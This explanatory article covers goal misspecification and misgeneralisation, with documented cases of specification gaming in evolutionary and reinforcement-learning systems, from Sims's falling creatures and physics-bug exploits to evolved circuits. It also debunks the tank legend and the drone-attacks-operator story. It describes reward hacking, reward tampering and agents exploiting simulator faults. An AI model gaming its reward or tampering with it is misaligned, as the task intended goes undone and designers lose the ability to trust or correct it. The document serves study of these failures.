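# Goal misspecification and misgeneralisation in evolutionary and reinforcement-learning systems

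## How an optimiser comes to pursue the wrong goal, and how the cases were recorded

Goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation are two ways a machine-learning system ends up competently doing something its designers did not want. In misspecification, the formula that scores the system, or the simulated world in which it trains, does not match the task the designers intended. In misgeneralisation, the formula is correct, but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same score during training, and keeps pursuing it when circumstances change. Documented cases go back at least to 1994, when Karl Sims tried to evolve walking creatures in simulation and got tall ones that fell over. Recent cases involve language models.

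Most of the cases come from evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning (RL). An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and makes varied copies of the best. RL trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Both are optimisers because they search a very large space of possible behaviours for ones with a high score.

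### One generation and one training step

Suppose an engineer wants a robot that cleans a flat, and breeds its control program in simulation. She starts with a hundred candidate programs filled with random numbers, nearly all of them useless. In each generation, the evolutionary algorithm runs every candidate for ten simulated minutes and scores it with a formula called the fitness function. Her fitness function counts the pieces of litter that were visible to the robot's camera at the start but are not visible at the end. The algorithm keeps the twenty best candidates and discards the rest. It then makes five copies of each and changes the copies slightly at random, sometimes combining parts of two parents, to produce the next hundred candidates. After enough generations, the programs score well.

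In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018, journal version 2020), Lehman, Clune and colleagues compare digital evolution with horse breeding, where the breeder pairs the fastest animals in the hope of faster foals. The comparison is limited because a breeder who notices that the fastest mare bites can leave her out, whereas a fitness function penalises biting only if someone included it in the formula.

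The engineer could use RL instead. The robot then has a policy, usually a neural network, which takes in the current camera image and puts out a probability for each possible action. The robot takes an action, the simulator works out the consequences, and back come a new image and a reward. After a few minutes of this, the learning algorithm adds up the reward that followed each action and adjusts the network, so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more probable and the others less so. In one of the simplest versions of the method, the change to the network's parameters θ after action a in situation s is

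Δθ = α (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to that action, G is the total reward that followed, b is the reward normally expected, and α is a small step size. The last term gives the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. Only G reflects how good the action was. If actual tidying and some unrelated trick both lead to a G of 40, the algorithm strengthens both by the same rule.

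So neither method has access to what the engineer wants. The policy receives camera images, which contain plenty of information about the flat, but only the score ranks one behaviour above another. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments built around this separation. Each environment gives the agent a reward and also computes a "performance function", which measures how well the agent does what the researchers intended. The researchers can see when the two numbers diverge, but the performance function is hidden from the agent and the training process. When people in this field write that an algorithm "cheats" or "exploits" something, they are using shorthand for the procedure above, and the words need not imply any awareness that a rule exists.

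### Three ways for the cleaning robot to fail

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to clean a flat, but scores it by how little litter is in view of the camera. The clean flat is her intended objective, and the score is a measurable proxy for it. A robot that shoves crisp packets under the sofa gets full marks sooner than one that carries each packet to the bin. Her objective is misspecified, and the fix is to change what she scores. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, use a nearly identical example, in which a robot minimises visible clutter by hiding things in the wrong cupboards. They explain that engineers use proxies because the real objective is often achieved too rarely early in training for an agent to learn from it, or is hard to express as a formula. The engineer in the first example has the second problem, since "clean" is hard to define mathematically.

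Suppose she fixes the score so that it penalises every item left in the flat outside the bin. But her simulator has a bug that lets an object pushed hard into a corner slip through the floor and out of the simulated world. Training now produces a robot that rams litter into corners. The objective is reasonable, but the environment is faulty, and in a real flat the same behaviour would not remove any litter.

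Both of these failures count as misspecification, a gap between the task as implemented and the task as intended. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call the resulting behaviour specification gaming and define it as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In RL it is usually called "reward hacking". They count the training environment as part of the specification, and argue that the problem with a simulator bug is the false assumption behind it. For example, someone designing a real traffic-routing system might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes. Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from faulty environments because the repairs differ, but they concede that the boundary is fuzzy. It is fuzzy for the cleaning robot too, since the engineer could either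 fix the collision code or leave the bug alone and count the items in the bin.

An optimiser can learn the wrong goal even when the score and the simulator are both right. A robot might train to collect litter in simulated flats where the bin is always red and nothing else is. "Put litter in the bin" and "put litter in the red container" then earn identical rewards in every practice run, so the reward doesn't favour either goal. In a home with a grey bin and a red toy chest, the robot could fill the toy chest with rubbish, while still navigating and gripping well and missing no litter. This is goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a learned program competently pursuing an undesired goal that gave good performance in training but gives bad performance in new situations. The difference between the practice flats and the customer's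 home is called a distribution shift. The standard example is a video-game agent that learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin, which was always there in training.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from ordinary failure under a distribution shift because the agent remains competent. If the robot had met a thick carpet and spun its wheels, its failure would have been one of capability. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this capability misgeneralisation and gives a practical reason for the distinction. If an agent plans using a learned model of how the world responds to its actions, improving that model should reduce incompetent behaviour. But if the agent also evaluates its plans by a systematically wrong goal, the same improvement can make matters worse by helping it plan more effectively towards that goal, just as a better gripper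 and a better map would help the robot put more rubbish in the toy chest.

In clear cases, we can distinguish misspecification from goal misgeneralisation by working out how the bad behaviour would have scored in training. Hiding litter under the sofa scores high on the camera measure, and ramming it through the floor scores high in the buggy simulator, so both result from misspecification. Filling the toy chest in the customer's home would score badly, although no one computes the score there, so it results from goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can occur in the same robot, when the engineer specifies the goal imperfectly and the learned goal then generalises badly as well. Some behaviour is also hard to classify. Krakovna and colleagues discuss reward tampering, where an agent interferes with the mechanism that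 stores or computes its reward, as a problem of specification, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that it can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation.

### Goodhart's law, and what "superhuman" means

People often sum up the trouble with proxies as Goodhart's law, in the common wording "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The name comes from Charles Goodhart, whose essay on the subject dealt with British monetary policy. Lehman and colleagues mention Campbell's law alongside it, for the same observation about metrics in human institutions. Pupils whose teachers mark only the answers have a reason to copy from each other. The law is a saying, though, and a loose one. It leaves open how hard one can push on a measure before the measure breaks, how badly it breaks, and whether some measures never do. (Theorems and controlled experiments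 on proxies take up those questions later.)

Winning seems to be a reliable measure of success in chess and Go, because a program rewarded for winning does what everybody wants when it wins. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its Move 37 in the second game looked so odd that some players suspected the operator had made a mistake. The poker program Libratus, which like AlphaGo only had to be good at its own game, beat top professionals in 2017. Its developer Noam Brown recalls that it sometimes bet around $10,000 into a $100 pot.

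In the cases below, "superhuman" means scoring higher on the proxy than people do. An agent that is superhuman in this sense may lack general intelligence and may fail at the task. For example, a boat-racing agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race.

Nothing inside the optimiser distinguishes an ingenious solution from a loophole. Krakovna and colleagues place the two on one spectrum, according to how correct the specification was, and say they have no objective way of telling them apart. They add that the judgement depends on the purpose. An ingenious loophole is a good sign to someone testing whether a new RL algorithm can find high scores, but a problem for someone who wants the task done. They also point out that when a specification is slightly wrong, a mediocre algorithm may miss the loophole and produce roughly the intended behaviour, while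 a very good one finds the loophole. If so, a specification may have caused no trouble for years because the optimiser was too weak to exploit its flaws.

### How the catalogue was made

For a long time, researchers shared these stories by word of mouth, often at conferences, while they fixed the bug, reran the experiment and published the version that worked. To record such cases in evolutionary computation, Lehman and colleagues sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 anecdotes representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone who co-wrote a selected submission became a co-author of the article, so the accounts are first-hand. The anecdotes fall into four groups, two of which are failures in the sense used here: misspecified fitness functions, and "unintended debugging", in which evolution exploited unnoticed faults in simulators or hardware.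 The other two groups are pleasant surprises: solutions better than the experimenters had expected, and solutions strikingly similar to those in biology.

The article first appeared in 2018, and in April of that year a public list covered other kinds of AI as well. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna (2018) merged several lists into one and invited anyone to add to it through a form. She credited Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, among others, with collecting examples. Her rough standard for including behaviours was that they be "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". The list held about 60 entries by April 2020, when Krakovna and eight DeepMind colleagues published their general account.

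The largest recent addition is *AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented, and the other ten come from interviews, blog posts and papers. The anecdotes cover games, robotics, image generation, language models and scientific discovery. Most describe surprises that arose while people were trying to do something else. The collection mostly excludes tests in which researchers build a scenario to see whether a model will blackmail somebody or hide its actions. This makes it less dramatic but more useful, since nobody had arranged for the behaviour to occur.

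The three catalogues overlap considerably. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped organise the first, and both are co-authors of the newest, along with Krakovna. The boat race appears in both the DeepMind post and the 2026 collection. Adding the totals together would count some cases more than once, and the lists are not independent confirmation of one another.

### How much weight the collections bear

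None of these collections yields a failure rate. The call for submissions reprinted by Dharna and colleagues asks for stories in which AI surprised its creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe. The collections therefore include surprising successes but not ordinary ones. Lehman and colleagues also selected about a third of the submissions they received for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They write that a gap between the intended and the actual selection criterion is probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises its practitioners. This compares kinds of surprise and does not measure the share of experiments that go wrong. *AI Finds A Way* concludes that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace" in modern AI, which may well be true, but a collection of surprises cannot establish it.

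There is also bias in the other direction, because researchers have an incentive to patch an embarrassing exploit and move on, so many real cases never reach a list. The lists also omit exploits that nobody detected, which might be the most worrying.

One well-documented case in a catalogue is enough to prove that a given kind of failure happens. Recurrence across unrelated methods is some evidence that the failure is general. Dharna and colleagues note that evolutionary algorithms and RL have produced closely related exploits in simulated walking, which suggests that the cause is not a quirk of either method. Their argument is stronger here because it does not depend on knowing how many experiments were run in total.

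Once a reader knows that the robot hides litter under the sofa, the flaw in a camera-based score looks obvious, and the engineer looks careless. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about this effect of hindsight and ask them to give the original experimenters some leeway. The request is reasonable. A reader who concludes that only careless people write bad objectives will expect care to solve the problem, but many of these objectives came from specialists who had thought about them and had colleagues check them.

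The records also depend on memory. In their call, Dharna and colleagues concede that such anecdotes usually travel orally, so that "we do not know to what extent they are true". They sensibly asked for first-hand accounts, quoted the researchers directly, and listed the source of each story. But a first-hand account can still be a recollection. Brown's description of Libratus, for example, comes from a 2023 interview, six years after the match. Explanations are also less reliable than observations. In one robotics experiment in the collection, a program that was supposed to set fair challenges for two agents appeared to raise its own score by applying stronger forces to one than to the other. The researchers never fully worked out how it told the two apart. A case deserves most trust when a paper prints the scoring formula and a video or log records the behaviour, and less when someone explains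 years later why it happened.

### Two famous stories that do not hold up

The best-known cautionary tale in machine learning has no traceable source. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It performed perfectly until the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, where it did no better than chance. The original photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather rather than detect tanks.

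Gwern Branwen's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects several decades of retellings, which differ in nearly every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and are photographed in sunshine in some versions and under cloud in others. In the version told by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, the photographs differed because the laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently, not because of the weather. No version can be traced to a report, a named researcher or a date. A 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, among the earliest versions in print, introduces the story as a "legend". Jeff Kaufman noticed that Hubert Dreyfus repeated it without that word in a book published the same year. Kaufman also looked for the original story. In *Detecting Tanks*, he considered a real image data set as the possible origin but ruled it out because the story was already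 in print in 1992.

Branwen's reconstruction starts from an email that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin sent in 2013. Fredkin remembered attending a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting at the end that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anybody had confirmed this. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did publish work in 1964 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs, and Kanal later recalled that it went well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A 1962 report from the same project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness, so the network could not have used the cue in the story. On this account, Fredkin's unanswered question became an anecdote, and secrecy kept anyone from correcting it. The link between Fredkin's talk and Kanal's project is conjecture,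 and the classified reports leave some doubt, but the story as people tell it almost certainly never happened.

Similar things have happened, which is a good reason to use real cases instead of the tank story. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich on a project to identify 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. The classifier performed surprisingly well, but an analysis of which pixels mattered showed that it relied on the bubbles and ignored the insects. As with the toy chest, the feedback was correct and a cue coincided with the right answer, although "goal" is a strained term for a program that only labels pictures.

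The second story is more recent, and the officer who told it withdrew it within days. According to PolitiFact, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone test at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator had to approve each strike. The operator sometimes refused, so the drone killed the operator. After it was trained not to do that, it attacked the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. According to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga*, Hamilton told the audience, "We were training it in simulation".

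On 2 June the Society added a notice to its website in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson told Full Fact that the service had run no such simulation (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023). Full Fact could not check every exercise the Air Force might have conducted, but found no evidence that the event took place.

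Hamilton maintained that one could see the outcome was plausible without running the experiment. The story is coherent as a thought experiment about a badly written reward, but the way RL works gives some reason to doubt it as first told. An agent that learns by trial and error can only strengthen actions it has tried, so somebody would have had to build a simulator in which the drone could fire on its operator, the operator's death removed the veto, and the drone kept earning points afterwards. A real experiment would have left a reward function and a simulator for others to inspect, and nobody has produced either.

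## Simulated bodies that fall, twitch and glide instead of walking

Karl Sims, who worked in computer graphics at the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, wanted animated creatures that moved plausibly without a person designing every movement. In 1994 he evolved them in a simulated world with gravity, friction and flat ground. Each creature was a set of rigid rectangular blocks connected by joints, and evolution shaped both its body and the controller that moved it.

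A creature's genome was a graph of connected nodes. Each node specified the dimensions of one kind of block, the type of joint that attached it to the rest of the body, and a small network of artificial neurons inside it. A connection could lead back to the same node, so one node could produce a chain of identical segments or several similar legs, each with its own copy of the neurons. Sensors measured joint angles and contacts, and the neurons turned those readings into forces at the joints. Sims typically kept 300 creatures and let the best fifth survive each generation. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on 32 processors.

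### Towers that fell over

Sims scored creatures on land by their average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or snake-like crawling. Lehman and colleagues report that they instead evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and that some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

The incentive is easy to calculate. Take a uniform column of height h whose base does not slip. Its centre of mass starts directly above the base and ends up on the ground, h/2 to one side. Averaged over ten seconds, its horizontal speed is

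v = (h/2) / 10 = h/20 metres per second

A 2-metre column scores 0.1 metres per second and a 20-metre column scores 1 metre per second, which is a slow walking pace. The column needs no joints, sensors or neurons. A taller column always scores higher, provided it lands before the ten seconds are up. Starting from a lean of six degrees, a 20-metre column falls in about four seconds, and a column would have to be about 120 metres tall to take the full ten.

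Evolution can also reach a tall body in small steps, because any mutation that lengthens a block immediately raises the score. A leg helps only when its shape, its joint and the timing of its forces are all roughly right. Sims scaled each mutation to the size of the number it changed, so a block that was already tall could grow in larger jumps, which probably made towers even easier to evolve.

Sims kept the formula and changed the starting conditions. He first ran each simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had settled at a stable minimum height, so a tower would collapse before scoring began. This settling period is the fix he described, although some later accounts say that he capped the creatures' height. The following runs produced creatures that crawled, hopped or moved like inchworms, and a few that rocked themselves forward by wagging a limb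 in the air.

Sims also built safeguards into his formula for swimming. It used the greatest distance from the starting point, so swimming in circles earned little, and it gave extra weight to speed late in the test, so a single push at the start was not enough. *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, his web page about the project, links to a film of outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating".

### Two attempts to reward jumping

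Peter Krčah later used a different simulator to breed similar creatures to jump as high as possible. His first fitness function was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were real jumpers, about 15 centimetres tall, that rose about 7 centimetres off the ground, but some runs produced tall, static towers. If weight is evenly spread, the centre of gravity of such a jumper starts at 7.5 centimetres and peaks at 14.5. A motionless tower 30 centimetres tall scores higher because its centre of gravity is at 15 centimetres.

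Krčah then changed the objective to the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start. A tower that stands still scores zero on this measure. The new runs produced some extremely tall creatures that scored almost ten times better, but when Krčah watched them, he saw that they weren't jumping. Each had a "head" of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up into the air as the body turned over.

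The revised formula tracked the block that was lowest at the start, even after the creature had turned upside down. Sims had scored his own jumpers by the height of whichever part was lowest at each moment. On that measure, an inverted pole scores only the height of its head, which is close to the ground. However, a tall body that pulled its foot up quickly while falling would still score some points.

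### Free energy from faulty physics

Unlike a falling tower, Sims's early swimmers broke the laws of motion, because his simulator used the Euler method, the simplest way of advancing a simulation from one moment to the next. The method takes the current position and velocity, assumes that velocity and force stay constant for a short interval Δt, and computes the new values. This is accurate enough for slow movement, but it creates energy from nothing when a body moves quickly back and forth.

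An oscillator shows why. Let x be the displacement of a part on a spring, v its velocity and ω its frequency in radians per second. One Euler step gives

x′ = x + vΔt

v′ = v − ω²xΔt

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), and in a real frictionless oscillator it never changes. Putting the new values into the same formula, the cross terms cancel and leave

E′ = E · (1 + (ωΔt)²)

So every step multiplies the energy by a number greater than one. At a thousand simulator steps per second, a limb that swings once a second has ω ≈ 6.28 and gains about 4 per cent in energy each second, which the drag of the water would easily absorb. A limb that shakes ten times a second gains proportionally a hundred times as much energy at each step, so its energy grows about 51-fold in one second.

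These figures are illustrative, and a swimming creature is more complicated than a spring, but they fit what happened. Lehman and colleagues describe creatures that twitched small body parts rapidly and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds. The smallest parts could shake fastest because Sims set a joint's strength by the cross-section of the parts it connected, while a part's mass grew with its volume. Shorter time steps alone would have been a weak remedy, because energy grows at a rate of about ω²Δt per second. Halving the step halves that rate, but a creature can restore it by twitching 1.4 times as fast. The simulator that Sims eventually published used a more accurate method, which estimated its own error and shortened the step when necessary.

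Sims's collision code had a separate fault. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own blocks together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air, and evolution produced jumpers that relied on this. Sims concluded that evolving creatures would inevitably find any energy leak in a simulator, even a rounding error. Off-the-shelf physics engines have faults too. Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs with such engines and drew attention to the engines' deficiencies. During development of the video game NERO, released in 2005, evolving robots acquired a wiggle that carried them straight up vertical walls because of a little-known bug in a commercial game engine.

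Nick Cheney and colleagues found a subtler exploit when they evolved soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which were assumed to be more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. The steps were then long enough for the bottom cells to sink into the ground before the simulator checked for a collision and pushed them out with an upward force. A cell falling at 1 metre per second sinks up to 1 millimetre in a step of a thousandth of a second, but up to 1 centimetre in a step of a hundredth. If the corrective force acts like a spring, its stored energy grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step can supply a hundred times as much energy. This spurious energy made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

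The inaccuracy in Sims's swimmers came from how the creatures moved, but in Cheney's robots the shape of the body also determined how accurately the simulator modelled it. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground, and changed how the time step was calculated.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck. The incoming plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the plane quickly while limiting the mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, so he became suspicious when near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and turned to the simulator. The evolved programs were braking with a force that would have torn a real aircraft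 apart, but its value was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but the exact mechanism is a little unclear, because standard floating-point numbers overflow to infinity, while whole numbers usually roll over. The way Feldt caught it resembles Krčah's experience. Both got a score that was too good for the difficulty of the task and had to look beyond the score to explain it.

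### Hide-and-seek, and a game inside a neural network

Agents trained by reinforcement learning find the same kinds of fault. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated environment with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The hiders, who had a head start, earned reward for staying out of sight, and the seekers earned it for finding them. The researchers hoped competition would lead both teams to use the objects inventively.

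Dharna and colleagues recount that the first playground had no boundary, so the hiders held a movable wall between themselves and the seekers and ran backwards forever. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. Training then went much as they had hoped for a while. The hiders blocked doorways with boxes, and the seekers brought ramps and jumped over the walls.

The seekers then learned to surf, climbing a ramp onto a box and riding the box to the hiders' shelter. A person standing on a real crate can't move it forward by trying to run, because their feet push the crate backwards. In this simulator, an agent's movement command applied a force directly to its own body, whether or not it was touching the ground. This force didn't push the box backwards, so agent and box could travel together. The hiders also exploited the simulator. Removing the ramps was a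 sound strategy, but they did it through a fault in the contact physics. When they pushed a ramp into a corner of the playground at just the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

Cheney's robots and OpenAI's hiders came from systems with different algorithms, objectives and simulators, yet both gained from solid objects passing through surfaces that should have stopped them. This is stronger evidence that the problem is general than a repeated anecdote about walking would be.

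A simulator can also be a neural network trained to imitate a game. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built one for the shooting game Doom. One network compressed each frame into a short list of numbers, and another learned to predict the next list from the current one and the player's action. Together they formed a playable imitation of Doom. A very small controller could then train entirely inside it, which often takes much less computation than running the original game. Doom is a standard RL test, but Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller with an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES, so the case belongs to both reinforcement learning and evolutionary computation.

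In early experiments, the controller moved in a way that stopped the monsters in the network's imitation of the game from firing any fireballs during some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller's movements made it fade away, which no movement does in the real game. The predicting network had learned from recorded play and was unreliable in situations unlike the recordings. Training steered the controller towards those situations because it scored well there. The controller could also read the network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to having access to all the memory of the game engine instead of only the picture on the screen. A policy that exploits the network's errors fails in the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber made the errors harder to exploit by adding randomness to the network's predictions, so that a policy which depended on one exact wrong prediction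 no longer scored well reliably.

A programmer can find and correct the line of code behind Sims's collision bug, but a learned model's errors occur wherever its training data were sparse and cannot be traced to a line of code.

### Walking without feet

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury. They planned to find thousands of different gaits in simulation, so that a damaged robot could try a few promising ones and settle on one that still worked.

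The researchers collected the gaits with MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each type instead of the best candidates overall. They defined a type by the proportion of time that each of the six feet spent on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, each with its own place in a grid. The algorithm picks a stored gait at random, alters it slightly, simulates it for five seconds and records how far the robot travelled. If the new gait goes further than the one stored under its combination, it replaces it. After 40 million repetitions, the grid held about 13,000 gaits.

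One of the combinations is zero ground contact for all six feet. The team assumed that no gait could achieve this, but the algorithm found one in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows with its feet in the air. Lehman and colleagues add that the simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, to measure the steady gait instead of the starting position. Otherwise, the feet touching the ground before the flip would have counted as contact.

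A simulated humanoid later did something similar. The usual test ends the run as soon as the humanoid's torso drops below a certain height. This saves computing time and makes learning easier, because otherwise a policy that walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed on the floor would have its good steps marked down for what came afterwards. Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed the rule to see what their algorithm would find. The humanoid fell over at once and propelled itself along on its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Each foot almost never touched the ground.

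The resemblance is weaker evidence of a general tendency than Dharna and colleagues suggest, because the two algorithms share a good deal. *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that also fills a grid of foot-contact proportions with the best-performing policy for each combination. It uses RL to work out how to change the policy to increase speed and to increase each foot's contact with the ground. It then mixes these changes using random weights, which an evolutionary method adjusts towards empty or poorly filled parts of the grid. The weights can be negative, and negative weights on contact for both feet push the policy to keep both off the ground.

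Both teams had, in effect, asked for the fastest way to move without using the feet, and it was surprising that one existed. The coincidence would have been more striking if two algorithms without such a grid had both produced footless walking.

### When a solution is a cheat and when it is an invention

Lehman and colleagues list elbow-walking among the unexpected but valid solutions. Dharna and colleagues call the same gait an exploit, and they put the hip-walking humanoid in a chapter on weaknesses in the training environment. The two groups disagree about what counts as the task, not about what the robots did.

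Whether a behaviour would work outside the test is a separate question from whether anybody wants it. People can answer the first by experiment, without knowing what the designer intended. If Sims's twitching swimmers were put into a simulator with accurate physics, their extra speed should vanish, and Feldt's brake would fail on any real runway. The falling towers are different, because a real tower also falls over. They count as failures only because Sims wanted locomotion that a creature could keep up, and average velocity over ten seconds did not capture that. This partly answers Krakovna and colleagues, who saw no objective way to tell an ingenious solution from a loophole, because experiments can settle part of the distinction, though the rest depends on the designer's purpose.

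Elbow-walking breaks no law of physics, and a gait that needs no feet might be useful to a robot with damaged feet. But the physical hexapod measures how far it has moved with a depth camera mounted on top. Cully and colleagues found that when damage made the robot flip over, the camera gave absurd readings of several metres, which they reset to zero so that those gaits would be scored as poor. An upside-down gait that was the best of its type in simulation would therefore probably have been scored as worthless on the real robot.

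The hip-walking humanoid is hard to call a cheat, because Batra and colleagues had deliberately removed the rule against falling and were looking for whatever behaviour emerged. The same movement would be a failure in a robot that had to carry a tray.

Whether an unexpected solution counts as a success depends on the aim, as two experiments with robot arms show. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated arm when evolution began taking five times as long, because a change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved controllers still reached the target by turning the elbow slowly away and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole arm round. This would be an excellent way to control an arm with a broken motor, but for the researchers it was a symptom of a bug. Another team disabled a robot's gripper on purpose,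 expecting that the arm could then only push a small box around clumsily. The evolutionary algorithm MAP-Elites found a way to strike it so that the box forced the fingers open and lodged between them, which gave the robot a good grip but undid the condition the experimenters meant to study.

The behaviours of OpenAI's hiders divide in the same way. Pushing a ramp through a solid wall would fail outside the simulation, so it is an exploit by any definition. Running away with a portable screen would work in a large enough real field. The researchers ruled it out because they wanted richer strategies, but an army testing ways to evade pursuit might have kept it.

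Sometimes the only missing requirement is that the movement should look right. Sims counted any travel over land as "walking", so he was content with creatures that rocked themselves along. *Emergent Morphology*, an account of evolving animated figures, describes extra fitness terms that make movement more realistic by rewarding figures for holding their heads high and penalising them for moving their heads about or hitting them on the ground. These terms let an algorithm score a matter of taste, but they are proxies too. In a system where the body evolves freely, rewarding a high head could favour creatures with very long necks, similar to the tall creatures that Sims had to get rid of.

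## Circuits and digital organisms that exploited the experimental set-up

An engineer can avoid faulty simulated physics by testing every candidate on real hardware. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex did this in the mid-1990s, when he evolved an electronic circuit directly on a chip. But an evolved circuit can come to depend on the chip's temperature, its power supply or neighbouring components.

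### A circuit that told two tones apart

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved circuits on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire. The chip had a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each linked to its four neighbours, and Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner. A cell normally works as a logic gate, which turns high or low input signals into a high or low output. Eighteen bits set what each cell computed and where its signals went, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. The evolutionary algorithm mutated and recombined these strings.

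The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would have been trivial with a clock, because the circuit could have timed each cycle of the tone, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

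To score a candidate, the equipment played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. The fitness function was

F = (1/10) · | k₁ Σ i(1 kHz) − k₂ Σ i(10 kHz) |

Here each i is the total for one burst, and k₁ and k₂ are two almost equal constants. A circuit scores close to zero if its average output voltage is the same for both tones, and gets the maximum if its output stays high for one tone and low for the other. Because of the absolute value, it doesn't matter which tone produces the high output. Partway through the run, the best circuit switched from a high output for the slow tone to a high output for the fast one.

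Thompson's measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. With both constants set to 1, a circuit that simply connected the input to the output therefore earned a small score, and evolution got stuck on such circuits. Thompson measured the effect and adjusted the constants until a plain connection scored zero. An earlier scoring method, which checked only whether the output voltage counted as high or low, had also failed, according to Thompson because the score has to reward very small improvements.

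The best of the 50 random circuits in the first generation always output 5 volts. After 220 generations the best circuit was mostly copying the input, and after 1,400 its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. By generation 3,500 the behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson ran the experiment to generation 5,000, which took more than two weeks at five seconds per test.

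Thompson then fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value to see which cells the circuit needed to work. Only 32 were necessary, and several of these had no connected path to the output. One cell computed a value that no other cell used, yet fixing that value severely damaged the circuit's performance. Such cells must have affected the rest of the circuit by some route other than the normal wiring, and he suggested the power supply lines or electromagnetic coupling.

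This is possible because the "logic gates" on the chip are amplifiers made of transistors. They behave like proper logic gates only when a designer follows rules that give each signal time to settle. Thompson imposed no such rules because he wanted to see what evolution could do with the physics of the silicon.

### Where the circuit stopped working

During evolution the chip's temperature stayed within 5°C of 31°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. The circuit still gave the right answer most of the time, but its output was no longer steady. At 43°C the output dropped briefly to 0 volts during the fast tone, and at 23.5°C it jumped briefly to 5 volts during the slow one. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended on the speed of its components,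 which changes with temperature.

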